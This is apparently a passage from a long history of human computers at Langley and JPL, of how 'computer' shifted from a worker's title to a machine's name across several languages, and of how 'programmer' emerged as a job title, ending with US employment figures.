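Langley's human computers moved into programming more gradually. The laboratory acquired an electronic computer from Bell in 1947, and a dedicated computing group headed by Sara Bullock prepared the machine's instructions and data on punched tape. Other human computers took on programming alongside their existing work.

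We know the most about West Area Computing, a segregated section of Black women that Langley set up during the war. Langley made its Black computers take a chemistry course at Hampton Institute before they started, even Miriam Mann, who already had a chemistry degree. Another woman accepted a job in the chemistry division, but Langley put her in West Computing because the division did not employ Black people in that post.

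Dorothy Vaughan, a mathematics teacher, joined in December 1943 for what she thought was a temporary war job. In 1949 she became head of the section and the organisation's first Black supervisor. An order of 5 May 1958, reproduced in the National Archives' *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson to all NACA Installations*, closed the section and moved ten women to integrated branches.

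The section closed because NASA, which took over from NACA that year, abolished its segregated facilities. The timing makes it look as if machines replaced the women, since electronic computing was growing at Langley and many of them joined its new Analysis and Computation Division. Desegregation opened other branches to Vaughan's staff, but it also ended the only kind of section that Langley had ever let a Black woman run. According to NASA's *Dorothy Vaughan* (2016), Vaughan became an expert Fortran programmer and worked on the Scout rocket. She also applied for other management posts before she retired in 1971 but never got one.

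Katherine Johnson had left West Computing long before it closed. Two weeks after she arrived in 1953, Vaughan sent her to help the engineers of the Flight Research Division, and she stayed. In 1960 she and the engineer Ted Skopinski wrote a report on how to choose a spacecraft's direction so that it would pass over a given place on Earth. She was the first woman in the division to be credited as an author.

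Two years later NASA was preparing to send John Glenn into orbit, with IBM computers in Washington, Cape Canaveral and Bermuda calculating his path. According to NASA's *Katherine G. Johnson*, Johnson recalled that Glenn asked the engineers to "get the girl" to run the same numbers through the same equations on her desk calculator, and that he was ready to go if she said they were good. The check took her a day and a half, and her figures matched the computers'.

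The account of the exchange with Glenn relies on Johnson's memory, in an interview for *Hidden Figures* more than fifty years later. The check she described could reveal a fault in the machine or a mistake in the program, but not a mistake in the equations, because she used the same ones. It was also far too slow to use during the flight, which lasted only a few hours. So by 1962 the machine was doing the production work, and a person with a desk calculator was checking it. Johnson later prepared backup charts so that Apollo astronauts could navigate if their electronics failed. She retired in 1986, having written or co-written 13 reports.

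Christine Darden had a harder time moving up. Langley hired her as a computer in 1967, after she had studied programming at college. She computed and programmed for five years without a promotion, and got out of the lower grades only after transferring to research on sonic booms. She then took a doctorate in engineering and became an engineer.

### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory

JPL's computers were nearly all women because of a decision by their supervisor, Macie Roberts. Weitekamp (2016), reviewing Nathalia Holt's book *Rise of the Rocket Girls*, says Roberts worried that a man would not be content in the group, since he could be promoted to engineer and the women could not. Sue Finley, who joined in 1958, said in *At 82, NASA pioneer Sue Finley still reaching for the stars* (2019) that Roberts also thought men wouldn't take instructions from her. Finley added that women were much cheaper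 to employ, and still are.

The advertisements said applicants did not need a degree, which women took to mean they could apply. Janez Lawson, who had a degree in chemical engineering, was hired this way in the early 1950s and became the first African American in a technical job at JPL. She later worked as a chemical engineer.

When electronic machines arrived, JPL sent its human computers to IBM's training schools, where they learned to write and correct Fortran. *Ladies Who Launch* (Distillations, 2017), a review of the same book, portrays the women as much readier than the male engineers to use the new tools. Finley thought the change was smaller than it looked. "It was math, and it was programming, but we didn't call it that," she said of her early work, in a NASA video quoted by CNN (2017).

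At JPL, having children was a bigger obstacle for women computers than learning Fortran. For a long time the lab did not let women keep their jobs once they had a baby. Helen Ling, who later ran the computing group, came back after giving birth in 1961 and rehired Barbara Paulson, who had also just had a child. Finley was away from 1963 to 1969. By the time she returned, machines had taken over the hand calculation, leaving little work for a woman who had not learned the new system, but Finley had taught it to herself from a manual before her first day back.

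In 1970 JPL changed the women's titles to "engineer". Ling encouraged women in her group to take degrees at night school, and JPL's *Slice of History* (2023) credits her with helping many of them become computer scientists and engineers. Unlike West Computing, JPL's group has no closing date, because its members changed tasks and then titles, and later recruits arrived with different qualifications.

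The new title was not always secure. Popular Science's *The Woman Who Helped Us Hear Juno* reports that in 2004 Finley lost the title of engineer and went from a salary to hourly pay because she had no degree. By then she had worked at JPL for about forty years and had helped write the program that rescued data from the Galileo probe to Jupiter after its main antenna failed to open.

### How programming became men's work

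Ensmenger argues that managers gave programming to women because they expected it to be routine clerical work. Programming turned out to need a good deal of ingenuity, and its status rose. By the mid-1950s people in the field preferred the title "programmer" to "coder", and for decades programmers tried to escape the older title's associations with low status and with women.

Goldstine's recollections in an interview with Light fit this account. Most of the men who programmed for him in the 1940s wanted doctorates in mathematics or physics and saw programming as a temporary way to earn money. He thought this made them bad programmers. Ambitious men had little reason to stay in programming until it offered a career.

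The change happened at different times in different places. The operators of the Navy's Mark II computer at Dahlgren were men from the start, while the computer project at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study employed mostly women as programmers until about 1951. In 1956 the Department of Labor still suggested programming as a career for women with mathematics degrees, though it preferred that they teach.

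Women who programmed still earned less than men and rarely took charge. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Women in early computing at LLNL*, one early employee recalls the laboratory saying that it had many men with families and "we feel they deserve the higher pay".

Women earned 37 per cent of American bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1984 and 18 per cent in 2016, Holt told PBS News Hour's *The unsung women heroes of America's space program*. These figures count degrees rather than jobs and begin almost forty years after ENIAC, so they can't show when men became the majority of programmers, but they do indicate that women's share of new entrants was falling at a time when employers had come to expect degrees. By the 1980s everyone Ling hired had an advanced degree in mathematics, computer science or engineering. Finley, who had studied art and left college after three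 years, says in NASA's *Susan Finley* that with her education she "would not be hired now at all".

Programming grew enormously, but the women who had computed by hand, and women like them, got a shrinking share of the jobs. An occupation can create many jobs and still be closed to the kind of people whose jobs it replaced.

### How long people went on computing

Langley was still hiring people as computers, Darden among them, more than twenty years after ENIAC, and McLennan and Gainer follow human computing there into the 1970s. The Human Computer Project, which collects the names of women who did this work for NACA and NASA, dates the end of human computing to the 1980s. It also counts mathematicians, "math aides" and data analysts, which may explain the later date. By then many of the people it includes were probably using machines for most of their arithmetic.

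Hand calculation lasted longest as a way of checking and backing up machines. JPL's *When Computers Were Human* (2016) has a photograph of a human computer in the control room in 1962, tracking the Mariner 2 spacecraft on its way to Venus. In the 1970s Paulson plotted the route of the Viking probes to Mars by hand to double-check the electronic results.

Weaker evidence suggests that the work survived elsewhere. A writer for the Dudley Observatory in New York State has given several talks on its women computers. After each one, somebody in the audience remembered departments of women doing low-level mathematics, some as late as the 1970s. These casual recollections don't establish that anyone in those departments still had the title "computer".

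### The careers that are easy to trace

Nobody knows what proportion of human computers became programmers, because there is no complete list of them. The Human Computer Project is still recovering names and job titles for Langley and its sister laboratories. McLennan and Gainer name about a dozen of the several hundred women who computed at Langley, and many of those they name worked there for decades. One of them, Elizabeth Kitrell Taylor, had expected to stay only until the end of the war. Women who did leave when the war ended are much harder to find.

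Holt ran into this problem at JPL. Some photographs of the computers had no captions, and many of the women had changed their surnames when they married. She contacted twelve women before she found the right Barbara Lewis, who had become Barbara Paulson. Paulson's career lasted 45 years, and she was still alive to describe it. Women who had worked at JPL for a year or two in the 1940s left much less of a record, and fewer of them were alive.

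The well-known stories are a poor guide to the typical one. Vaughan, Johnson, Finley and the ENIAC six are famous partly because they stayed. They could stay because an employer kept them on, they could arrange their family lives around the job, or they learned the new machines early. Barbara Canright, JPL's first computer, left in 1943, after about four years, to have a baby.

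## How the name passed from the worker to the machine

When Langley hired Christine Darden as a computer in 1967, most English speakers already took the word to mean a machine. By then the word had had both meanings for more than a century. The usual account, in which machines took over both the work and the name in the 1940s, leaves out most of that period.

### The dated evidence

English took "compute" from French and Latin words for calculating. *computer / compute* (2025), an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins, notes that scholars in eighth-century England already used the Latin *computus* for working out the dates of church feasts. Richard Braithwaite was also writing about reckoning time in 1613 when he mentioned "the truest computer of Times", who had put the length of a human life at seventy years.

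| Year | Wording | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| 1613 | "the truest computer of Times" (Braithwaite) | A person |
| 1852 | "Telegraphic computer" (Fuller's advertising) | A cardboard calculating disc |
| 1869 | "a patent computer" (Marian Harland's novel *Phemie's Temptation*) | An imaginary machine |
| 1892 | "A Computer Wanted" (New York Times) | A person |
| 1897 | "a computer made by Mr. W. Cox" (the journal *Engineering*) | A kind of circular slide rule |
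| 1927 | A slide rule "enables the computer to multiply and divide" (a surveying textbook) | A person |
| 1945 | "the device is primarily a computer" (John von Neumann) | The planned electronic machine EDVAC |
| 1946 | "an automatic computer" (George Stibitz) | A machine |
| 1947 | "electronic digital computers" (Jan Rajchman) | Machines |
| 1950 | "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess" (Claude Shannon) | A machine |
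| 1964 | "carelessness of the computer or failure of the machine" (a mathematics textbook) | A person |

The quotations from 1897, 1927 and 1964 come from *"computer" person who computes* (Funk, 2013), a newsgroup discussion in which participants compared the Oxford English Dictionary's examples with old textbooks.

In the 1869 novel, a young woman in a shop runs her pen down a column of figures, and her eyes follow the nib as if it were the pointer of a "patent computer". The Wordorigins entry infers from the word "patent" that readers would otherwise have thought of a person. That seems right, and the seller of the 1852 disc had also put an adjective before "computer".

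Von Neumann's sentence is harder to interpret. In his draft plan for EDVAC, the machine meant to follow ENIAC, he argued that it would spend most of its time on arithmetic because it was "primarily a computer". The Wordorigins entry takes him to mean that the electronic device would do the work of a mechanical one. But the sentence makes equally good sense if he was thinking of a person with a desk calculator, or of anything that computes.

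Stibitz, a mathematician who had designed calculating machines at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was less ambiguous. In a lecture of July 1946 he said that an "automatic computer" was best suited to repetitive problems, in which many sets of data go through the same formulas. The Army's human computers had been doing this kind of work when they calculated firing tables. The lecture's printed title includes the words "Electronic Digital Computers", a year before Rajchman, an engineer at RCA, used them in a journal for mathematicians.

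The title of Shannon's 1950 paper "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess" has "computer" without a qualifier, so he evidently expected readers of the *Philosophical Magazine* to know that he meant a machine rather than an employee. Wordorigins cites the paper as an early example of the unqualified word, but the sentence it quotes has "a modern general purpose computer", which makes the title better evidence than the text.

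Historians date the change differently. Ceruzzi (1983), in *Reckoners*, a history of the first digital computers, says that the definition had changed by 1945, while Herbert Bruderer, a historian of technology writing for Communications of the ACM, says that computers were people until the 1950s. They are probably describing different speakers. The people who built the machines had changed their usage by about 1945, and everyone else followed over the next twenty years. In the 1964 textbook, *Numerical Approximation*, B. R. Morton still advised "the computer" to write his figures clearly. But the newsgroup member who quoted the passage remembered being startled by it as a student, so by then Morton's usage was already old-fashioned to some of his readers.

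Dictionaries are a poor guide to when the name passed to the machine because their editors keep old senses for a long time. *Webster's Third*, from 1961, still described a computer as someone who calculates latitudes, longitudes and areas for map-makers. Bruderer found "a person who computes" in a Chambers dictionary from 2011.

### "Human computer" as a retronym

A retronym is a new name for an old thing, needed once the old name has come to suggest something newer. Guitars became "acoustic guitars" after the electric guitar arrived. "Human computer" is also a retronym. When the Almanac Office wanted a computer in 1892, it had no reason to specify a human, because the word still meant a person.

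For a few years, writers needed an adjective to show whether a "computer" was a person or a machine. Bruderer explains that they used "digital computer" and "electronic digital computer" to separate the machines from human computers. That can't be the only reason, because "digital" also separated these machines from ones like the differential analyser. Turing's 1950 paper uses both "human computer" and "digital computer" because it compares the two, and "computer" alone could have meant either.

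People then called the machines simply "computers" but kept the adjective in "human computers." By 2005 Grier could call his history of the occupation *When Computers Were Human*, a title that would have puzzled anyone at Greenwich in 1840. If people one day have to write "human programmer" in ordinary sentences to be understood, "programmer" will have reached roughly the stage that "computer" had reached in 1950.

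### Stibitz's operators and IBM's calculators

Some of the change was deliberate. Before the war, Bell Labs employed five to ten women full-time to multiply and divide complex numbers, which are pairs of numbers that engineers used to describe the strength and timing of telephone signals. According to *Number, Please* (Ceruzzi, 1983), the Bell Labs chapter of *Reckoners*, each multiplication of two such pairs took four ordinary multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, and the women had to write down the intermediate results.

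Stibitz's first machine, which went into regular use in January 1940, carried out the whole sequence by itself. An operator, usually a woman, typed the numbers on a modified teletype connected to the machine, which was in another room. A division took about half a minute, roughly a third as long as it took a person with a desk calculator.

Once machines did the computing, it was unclear what to call the person at the keyboard. In 1945 Stibitz wrote that he would call these people "operators", "to distinguish them from 'computers' (machines)", a sentence Ceruzzi put at the head of his preface. Stibitz's only stated reason was to avoid confusion, so a technical reader in 1945 could evidently still have taken "computers" to mean people. ENIAC's six women became operators the same year.

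Stibitz could instead have resolved the confusion by calling the machines something else, as many people did. IBM built Harvard's Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator in 1944. When Harvard held a conference on the new machines in January 1947, the programme included talks on the "Mark I Calculator" and the "Mark II Calculator". Writers in the 1940s disagreed over whether the last letter of ENIAC stood for "Computer" or "Calculator". Sources also differ on the name of Stibitz's own first machine, which Ceruzzi calls the Complex Number Computer and IEEE Computer Society's *George Robert Stibitz* calls the Complex Calculator.

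IBM kept the word "calculator" for its next big machine, the Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator of 1948. According to a popular story, the company's head, Thomas Watson, avoided "computer" because it would make people think of workers losing their jobs. *The Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator*, IBM's own history of the machine, gives no reason for the name, and the story needs better evidence. IBM's earlier use of "calculator" for the Harvard machine, four years before, is enough to explain the choice.

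There is better evidence that IBM controlled its own vocabulary. In *Jim Cortada's "Inside IBM"*, a 2024 post to a historians' mailing list, Ceruzzi recalls that the company insisted on "Electronic Data Processing" instead of "Computer" and "diskette" instead of "floppy". One member of the 2013 newsgroup discussion remembered that in the late 1950s IBM sold its 704 as an Electronic Data Processing Machine. But IBM's customers still said "computer".

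"Calculator" had a disadvantage as a name for these machines because people already used it for a device on their desks. Ceruzzi defines a calculator as a device that performs the four operations of arithmetic on two numbers at a time, and he says this meaning didn't change. He argues that the first digital computers replaced the calculator together with the person who used it, her scratch paper and her list of instructions. Her job title, "computer", therefore suited the new machine better than "calculator" did.

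### One ending for people and tools

English speakers could make this switch without inventing a new word. Adding "-er" to a verb can form an *agent noun*, which names whoever does the action, or an *instrument noun*, which names a thing used to do it. A printer, for example, can be a person or a machine. English uses the endings "-ist" and "-ian" only for people, as in "chemist" and "librarian".

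Linguists disagree about how "-er" came to name both people and instruments. Their disagreement bears on whether the electronic machine inherited the worker's title or was given a name that anyone could have formed from the verb "compute".

Booij (1986), in *Form and meaning in morphology*, argues that the Dutch ending "-er" has one core meaning, which speakers extend to form the others. If English works the same way, people first used words like "computer" for workers and later extended them to tools. Olsen (2020), in *The relatedness of meaning in derivational patterns*, argues instead that English has two separate endings that happen to sound the same.

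One of Olsen's tests is to add the thing acted on. A scraper could be a piece of plastic, but "a scraper of the car window" can only be a person. By this test, Braithwaite's "computer of Times" is a person. Another test is to use the noun once for both senses. Olsen's example is "The lawn mower was friendly but required diesel fuel", which sounds wrong because no single meaning of "lawn mower" suits both halves. "The computer went home at five and weighed thirty tons" sounds wrong for the same reason.

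The history also supports her. Old English "-ere" nearly always named people. From about 1300, English speakers began using it for tools too, under the influence of Norman French, which had a separate ending for tools. One early example was "counter", from the Old French *comptoir*, an instrument for counting. *Comptoir* and "compute" both go back to the Latin *computare*, so English had a word from this root for a calculating device some three centuries before Braithwaite wrote of a human computer.

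Rainer (2005), in *Typology, Diachrony, and Universals of Semantic Change in Word-Formation*, tried to find out when Spanish speakers began to use the agent ending "-dor" for tools. If they had extended the names of workers to tools, each early tool name should have an older use for a person. Of the 22 oldest tool names he lists, only six certainly do, and a seventh depends on a doubtful date. Even the most promising, *pisador*, is weak evidence. It meant a treader of grapes before it meant a pestle, but Rainer doubts that anyone saw a pestle as a little grape-treader. He reaches no firm conclusion, but he points out that ordinary tools seldom take their names from workers, whereas workers quite often take theirs from tools. For example, people may call an orchestra's trumpeter "the trumpet", but nobody calls the instrument "the trumpeter".

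Luschützky and Rainer (2011), in *Agent-noun polysemy in a cross-linguistic perspective*, compared 82 languages that can form both nouns for people and nouns for tools by adding an affix to another word. In about 40 per cent of them, at least one affix served both purposes, though many of these overlaps did not arise from applying a word for a person to a tool. In the other languages, a worker's title couldn't become a machine's name as easily, because speakers would have to change the affix.

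Only some tools can have an "-er" name. *Instrumental -er nominals revisited* restates a rule that the linguists Malka Rappaport Hovav and Beth Levin proposed in 1992, that a tool can have such a name only if it can be the subject of the verb. A gadget opens tins, so it is a tin opener. A fork helps somebody eat but doesn't eat anything, so it isn't an "eater". By this rule, a pencil used for computing could never have become a "computer", but a machine that produced the answers could.

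The machine sense of "computer" probably came partly from the verb "compute" and partly from the job title. Fuller's disc and Cox's slide rule were aids for people doing calculations, and their makers could have named them from the verb without thinking of a worker. The human sense mattered more for the electronic machines. Stibitz had to exclude people from the word's meaning to use it as he wanted, and Turing explained a digital computer by describing what a human one did. Even so, the machine sense already existed when they wrote. It became the usual one in the following decades because machines multiplied and fewer people held the title. The "-er" ending would also allow "programmer" to name a device, and ENIAC's engineers had already called one of its units the master programmer.

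### French, Swedish and other languages

In French, the job title passed from people to machines and was then replaced by a new word, *ordinateur*. Bruderer says that *calculateur* and its feminine form *calculatrice* originally referred to people. By the 1950s, engineering students in Grenoble were taking a course called "Calculateurs électroniques", whose lecture notes survive in the collections of PATSTEC, the French programme for preserving scientific heritage. The entry for *ordinateur* by Quebec's language office (OQLF) gives the older French name for a modern computer as *calculateur à programme enregistré*, a calculator with a stored program.

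IBM France wanted a different name for its first commercial computer, the 650. François Girard, who ran its advertising, thought of asking his former teacher Jacques Perret, a professor of Latin literature at the Sorbonne. Depecker (*Que diriez-vous d'« ordinateur » ?*, 2015) prints Perret's reply of 16 April 1955 and says that IBM hoped a French name would show how well the company fitted into France at a time of anti-American feeling.

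Perret suggested *ordinateur*, which the standard nineteenth-century dictionary listed as an adjective for God, who brings order to the world. He liked that it readily supplied a verb, *ordiner*, and a noun for the activity, *ordination*. The noun already meant the making of a priest, but he thought few people knew the ceremony and that religion and accounting were far enough apart to avoid confusion. He rejected *combinateur* because *combine* suggests a shady scheme, and *digesteur* because it suggests digestion.

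Perret preferred *ordinatrice électronique*. IBM already used feminine agent nouns for other machines, such as *trieuse* for a sorter and *tabulatrice* for a tabulator, and the feminine would further separate the word from theology. IBM chose the masculine, and Depecker suspects this was because it sounded more powerful.

French thus ended up with an agent noun for the machine, as English did, but no clerk or astronomer's assistant had held it as a job title. Perret doesn't discuss *calculateur* in his letter. His remark about accounting may explain why, since a company selling machines to keep business records had little reason to name them after people who calculated the Moon's position.

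Sweden took longer to find a lasting word. In *Calling computers names in Swedish*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Carlsson (2017) objected to a historian's claim that Swedish had no word for a digital computer in the early days. He listed *matematikmaskin* (mathematics machine), *siffermaskin* (number machine), *datamaskin* (data machine), *kalkylator* and the newspapers' *elektronhjärna* (electron brain). The historian, Fleming (2017), searched the archives of two leading newspapers for his reply of the same title. He found "electron brain" from 1946, *matematikmaskin* established in 1947 and *datamaskin* in frequent use by 1956. Most of these words end in *maskin* (machine), so they were unlikely to be mistaken for job titles.

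In 1968 Börje Langefors, a professor at the technical university KTH in Stockholm, proposed shortening *datamaskin* to *dator*. KTH's press release *Här föddes "datorn"* (2006) says he modelled it on *motor* and *traktor*. The newspaper Dagens Nyheter adopted the word the next year, but according to KTH it did not become widespread until the 1980s.

Italian speakers followed the English pattern and used *calcolatore*, once a word for a person, for the machine. Russian speakers borrowed the English word as *kompjuter* after it had come to mean a machine. German *Rechner*, "reckoner", can mean a machine, but Bruderer notes that *Rechnerin*, with its feminine ending, always means a person. German speakers could therefore refer to the women who did so much of the calculating without a retronym.

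The same kind of machine did the same arithmetic in all these countries, but the worker's title passed to the machine in only some of them. The outcome depended on which word endings a language had, which words were already in use, and occasionally whom a company happened to ask for advice.

### Four things that can happen to a worker's name

Occupations in English show a similar range of outcomes.

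| Outcome | Name of the worker | Name of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes the name | Computer, later "human computer" | Computer |
| The worker keeps the name and uses the machine | Weaver | Power loom |
| Worker and machine share the name for a time | Typewriter, later "typist" | Typewriter |
| The name dies with the job | Lamplighter | None |

Grammatically, "weaver" could have become the name of a machine as easily as "computer" did. But weavers had used looms for thousands of years before anyone attached one to a steam engine, so the new machine was called a power loom. The person who tended it was still called a weaver, though the work had changed a good deal. Human computers' tools had names too, but the electronic machine did much more than a desk calculator or a slide rule, so neither name suited it.

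With "typewriter" the machine came first. Remington put its typewriter on sale in the 1870s, and the people offices hired to use it were soon called typewriters too. The newsgroup members found an 1895 example in the Oxford English Dictionary, from the book *How to Get Married*, which remarks that "the marriage of the type-writer and her employer" had become a standing joke. Rainer thinks names pass more often in this direction, from tool to worker.

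Several words could have replaced "typewriter" as the name for the worker, and one of the Sherlock Holmes stories uses "typewritist". "Typist" became the standard term, and this ended the ambiguity for good, since English uses "-ist" only for people.

Human computers could also have had a separate name, as typists did. Dictionaries list "computist", the IEEE Computer Society's biography of Stibitz uses it for the Bell Labs staff, and Bruderer has also found the spelling "computor", but neither word spread. "Typist" probably caught on because offices hired more and more typists after the typewriter arrived, and people needed an everyday word for them. Human computers were becoming operators, programmers and mathematicians, or leaving, so few people needed a new word for those who remained.

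No machine came to be called a "lamplighter" because no machine took over the job of going from lamp to lamp. With electric street lights, a person at a switch, and later a timer, could turn on a whole district at once. London still employs a handful of lamplighters for its remaining gas lamps, and the word refers only to people who do that work. "Programmer" would end in much the same way if ivoras's scenario came true.

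## How "programmer" became a human job title

In 1944, ENIAC's "master programmer" was a piece of equipment. The women who set up the machine were called "operators", and people in computing only came to be called "programmers" over the next few years. "Computer", by contrast, was a worker's title before it ordinarily meant a machine.

### Programme clocks, radio networks and IBM's patents

The word "program" literally means something written beforehand. English speakers have used it since the seventeenth century for notices and plans, such as concert programs. *What's in a name?* (De Mol and Bullynck, 2021) traces how engineers borrowed the word. On 11 January 1870 S. F. Estell patented a clock "that may be set to strike according to any required programme". A school, factory or railway station could use such a clock to ring its bells at the right times. Inventors later built "program devices"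 that made other machines, such as paper cutters and washing machines, carry out operations in a set order.

Radio engineers similarly had to connect each program to the right stations at the right moment. At first, an operator at each switching point listened for the cue that ended a program, then worked the keys to change the connections. As networks grew, operators could not manage all the switches, so engineers gave part of the work to relays. They called the equipment "program circuits", "program lines" and "program switching", so the word "program" spread from the broadcast to the wiring that carried it.

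IBM's engineers applied the word "program" to calculating machines. James Bryce wrote in an October 1937 patent application that his device would "enable the operator to program the sequence of transfers" between accumulators. A person was already doing the programming in 1937, but with the title "operator".

IBM's patents for the calculator it built for Harvard mention a "program tape". The Harvard staff called it a "control tape", and called their own work coding. De Mol and Bullynck attribute the difference to the two groups' backgrounds. IBM's engineers were thinking about automatic control, while the Harvard group approached the machine from mathematics and hand calculation.

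### ENIAC's master programmer

John Mauchly's short proposal for an electronic calculator included a "program device" that would pass results from one unit to another. De Mol and Bullynck date the proposal to 1943, but the Oxford English Dictionary quotations in d'Udekem-Gevers's 2009 mailing-list thread, *Origin of the words 'program' and 'programming'?*, date it to 1942.

When a unit of ENIAC finished an operation, it sent out a "program pulse", and the wiring determined which unit the pulse would start next. This was enough for a single run through a calculation, but a trajectory required repeating the same steps hundreds of times. The master programmer handled the repetition. The historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley describe it as "a pair of boxes stuffed with electronics" in *Where Code Comes From*, published in Communications of the ACM.

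The boxes contained counters and switches called steppers. Each stepper could start up to six different sequences of operations, and the counters recorded how many times each had run. To make ENIAC calculate fifty lines of a trajectory and then punch the result on a card, the operators could connect one output of a stepper to the units that calculated a line and another to the units that punched the card. They would set the counter to fifty, and after the fiftieth line the stepper would move on to the punching. A pulse to a special input could end the repetition early, for instance when the shell hit the ground. The master programmer could manage up to ten loops, one inside another.

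A human computer at Aberdeen had kept track of all this herself. The master programmer therefore took over the part of her work that Turing later assigned to a digital computer's "control".

Human programmers did not take their title from these boxes, unlike typists, who had once taken theirs from the typewriter. The verb "to program" could supply a name for a person or a machine, and radio already had human programmers, who chose and scheduled broadcasts. In computing, though, "programmer" first referred to a machine, and it lost that sense within a few years. Haigh and Priestley remark that by the 1950s "master programmer" would have read as a slightly odd job title. If people come to use "programmer" for an AI system, they will be reviving the word's earlier machine sense.

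### From circuits to people

Haigh and Priestley date the change in the meaning of "program" at the University of Pennsylvania to late 1945. Until then, the ENIAC team had spoken of "setting up" the machine for a problem, and "program" had usually meant a single operation set on one unit. By the end of the year, the team was using "programming techniques" to mean ways of planning a set-up.

In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, De Mol and Bullynck think this account makes the earlier meaning too narrow. They argue that engineers working on automatic control already used "program" for anything from one switch to a whole schedule of operations. Bryce's patent supports them, since his operator programs a sequence rather than a single step. In both accounts, though, the word was moving away from the hardware. In 1946 Haskell Curry and Willa Wyatt studied how to program ENIAC for ballistic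 work "as a problem in its own right". They broke each calculation into stages that could be joined together, and left the wiring diagrams until the end.

According to *Programming the ENIAC* (Shustek, 2016), ENIAC's staff began changing the machine in July 1947 so that it would follow coded instructions. On 12 April 1948 it started running a program of 840 instructions, which they had set on banks of ten-position switches. Preparing a problem now meant writing a list of instructions. In 1949 the British scientist Douglas Hartree defined programming as "drawing up a schedule of the sequence of individual operations" that a calculation required.

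The dictionary's first quotation for a human programmer in computing, at least among those posted to the mailing list, is from 1953, but there is an example from December 1951. At a conference that month, L. A. Ohlinger of Northrop Aircraft asked how many programmers and coders it took to keep a UNIVAC busy. J. L. McPherson answered that his organisation did not separate the two: "We have operators and programmers." The six ENIAC women had both planned the work and run the machine under the title of operator. By 1951 "operator" could mean only the person who ran the machine, and the person who planned the work was called a programmer.

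Ensmenger links the preference for "programmer" over "coder" to status, and adds that "to program" had military overtones of assembling and organising, which made the work sound more thoughtful. The engineers' earlier use of the verb would explain why it was available.

### Planning and coding

In reports of 1947 and 1948, Herman Goldstine and the mathematician John von Neumann described how to prepare a problem for a machine, but they did not call any of this work programming. The first step was to choose a method that reduced the mathematical problem to arithmetic. The second was to draw a flow diagram showing the operations, the repetitions and the points where the calculation could branch. The last was to write the coded instructions.

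The table of n² + n + 41, used earlier to illustrate de Prony's method, also shows how the stages differ. The mathematical stage establishes that the second difference is always 2. The flow diagram has one box for adding 2 to the previous first difference, another for adding the result to the previous value, and an arrow that leads back to the first box until n reaches 10. Coding turns each box into machine instructions, such as fetching the difference from its place in the store, adding 2 and putting the result back. De Prony's computers only had to be told the two additions, because they could see which figures to use.

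De Mol and Bullynck point out that computing groups worked in similar stages before they had automatic machines.

| Stage | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A mathematician chooses the method | A mathematician chooses the method |
| Planning | A planner writes a computing plan | A programmer draws a flow diagram and codes it |
| Arithmetic | Computers fill in the computing sheets | The machine calculates and operators tend it |
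| Checking | Other computers repeat or compare the work | Staff look for errors in the results and the code |

The machine took over the arithmetic, and programmers did the work of the planners. Some programmers had been human computers, but their new job descended from that of de Prony's algebraicists. This weakens the simple argument that programmers will disappear because human computers did. In the 1940s planning survived, and it grew because a machine needed instructions that a trained assistant did not need.

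Historians disagree about where planning ended and coding began. Haigh and Priestley say that Goldstine and von Neumann used "planning" for the mathematics and counted flow diagrams as part of coding, while De Mol and Bullynck place the diagrams under planning. Definitions also varied at the time. In 1954 a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, chaired by the programmer Grace Hopper, defined programming as planning plus coding. But R. V. Andree, in a 1958 book on programming the IBM 650, equated programming with drawing flow charts and called the remainder "mere coding." It is disputed whether coders ever existed as a separate job, but writers of the 1950s often ranked the task of coding below planning.

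### Analysts, software engineers and developers

Senior programmers soon had titles of their own. In 1959 the US Department of Labor described thirteen occupations in electronic data processing. De Mol and Bullynck say installations of the time distinguished a chief programmer or "systems analyst" from junior programmers. The senior person probably did more of the flow charts and the juniors more of the coding, though nobody could separate the two tasks neatly.

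The word "software" began in the 1950s as a joking opposite of "hardware", and it first appeared in trade journals around 1960, in advertisements. In a 1961 advertisement, the contractor Ramo-Wooldridge said it urgently needed "senior programmers" to help develop a large "software" package. De Mol and Bullynck suggest that the company had a commercial motive for using the word. It was not allowed to sell hardware to the military, and a word for programs as a product may have helped it sell them. Computer service firms adopted the word, which later became part of two more titles for programmers, "software engineer" and "software developer".

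American statisticians have used both "software engineer" and "software developer" for much the same occupation. In national figures for 2008, which the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions republished, 494,160 people were in the category "Computer Software Engineers, Applications". In the Maryland Department of Labor's figures for 2010, the corresponding category is "Software Developers, Applications". The statisticians had changed its name and code number, so workers could move from one category to the other without changing jobs.

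### The official definitions

According to *Computer Programmers*, a profile in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations, programmers "write, modify, and test code and scripts". They turn the designs of software developers and engineers into instructions a computer can follow. According to the Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers analyse what users need, design the software and plan how its parts will fit together. Some developers also write code, but it is "not their primary responsibility". The Bureau treats software engineers as a kind of developer.

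These definitions reverse the programmer's rise in the 1950s. The 1954 committee counted planning as part of programming, and Andree considered it the whole of programming. The Bureau now assigns most of the planning to developers, which leaves programmers with a job close to the old idea of a coder's.

The Bureau admits that the duties overlap in some businesses. The government's descriptions of the work make the boundary look even less firm. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* lists "Java Developer" as a job title for programmers. The official list of programmers' tasks, which WageDex's *Computer Programmers* reprints, covers both planning and coding, since it includes preparing detailed workflow charts and converting them into instructions.

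### Employment since 2000

People answer the household survey about their own jobs and those of the people they live with, while businesses answer the employer survey about their staff. The Bureau's projections also cover the self-employed, whom the employer survey leaves out. The household figures below count only full-time employees and come from FRED's *Employed full time*, a series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

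| Year | Programmers, household survey | Programmers, employer survey | Programmers, projections | Software developers, projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | – | – | – |
| 2003 | 492,000 | – | – | – |
| 2008 | 470,000 | 394,230 | – | – |
| 2009 | 431,000 | 367,880 | – | – |
| 2010 | 429,000 | – | about 363,000 | about 913,000 |
| 2015 | 450,000 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 422,000 | – | – | – |
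| 2023 | 375,000 | – | 139,400 | – |
| 2024 | 325,000 | – | 121,200 | 1,693,800 |
| 2025 | 352,000 | 92,230 | – | 1,717,800 |

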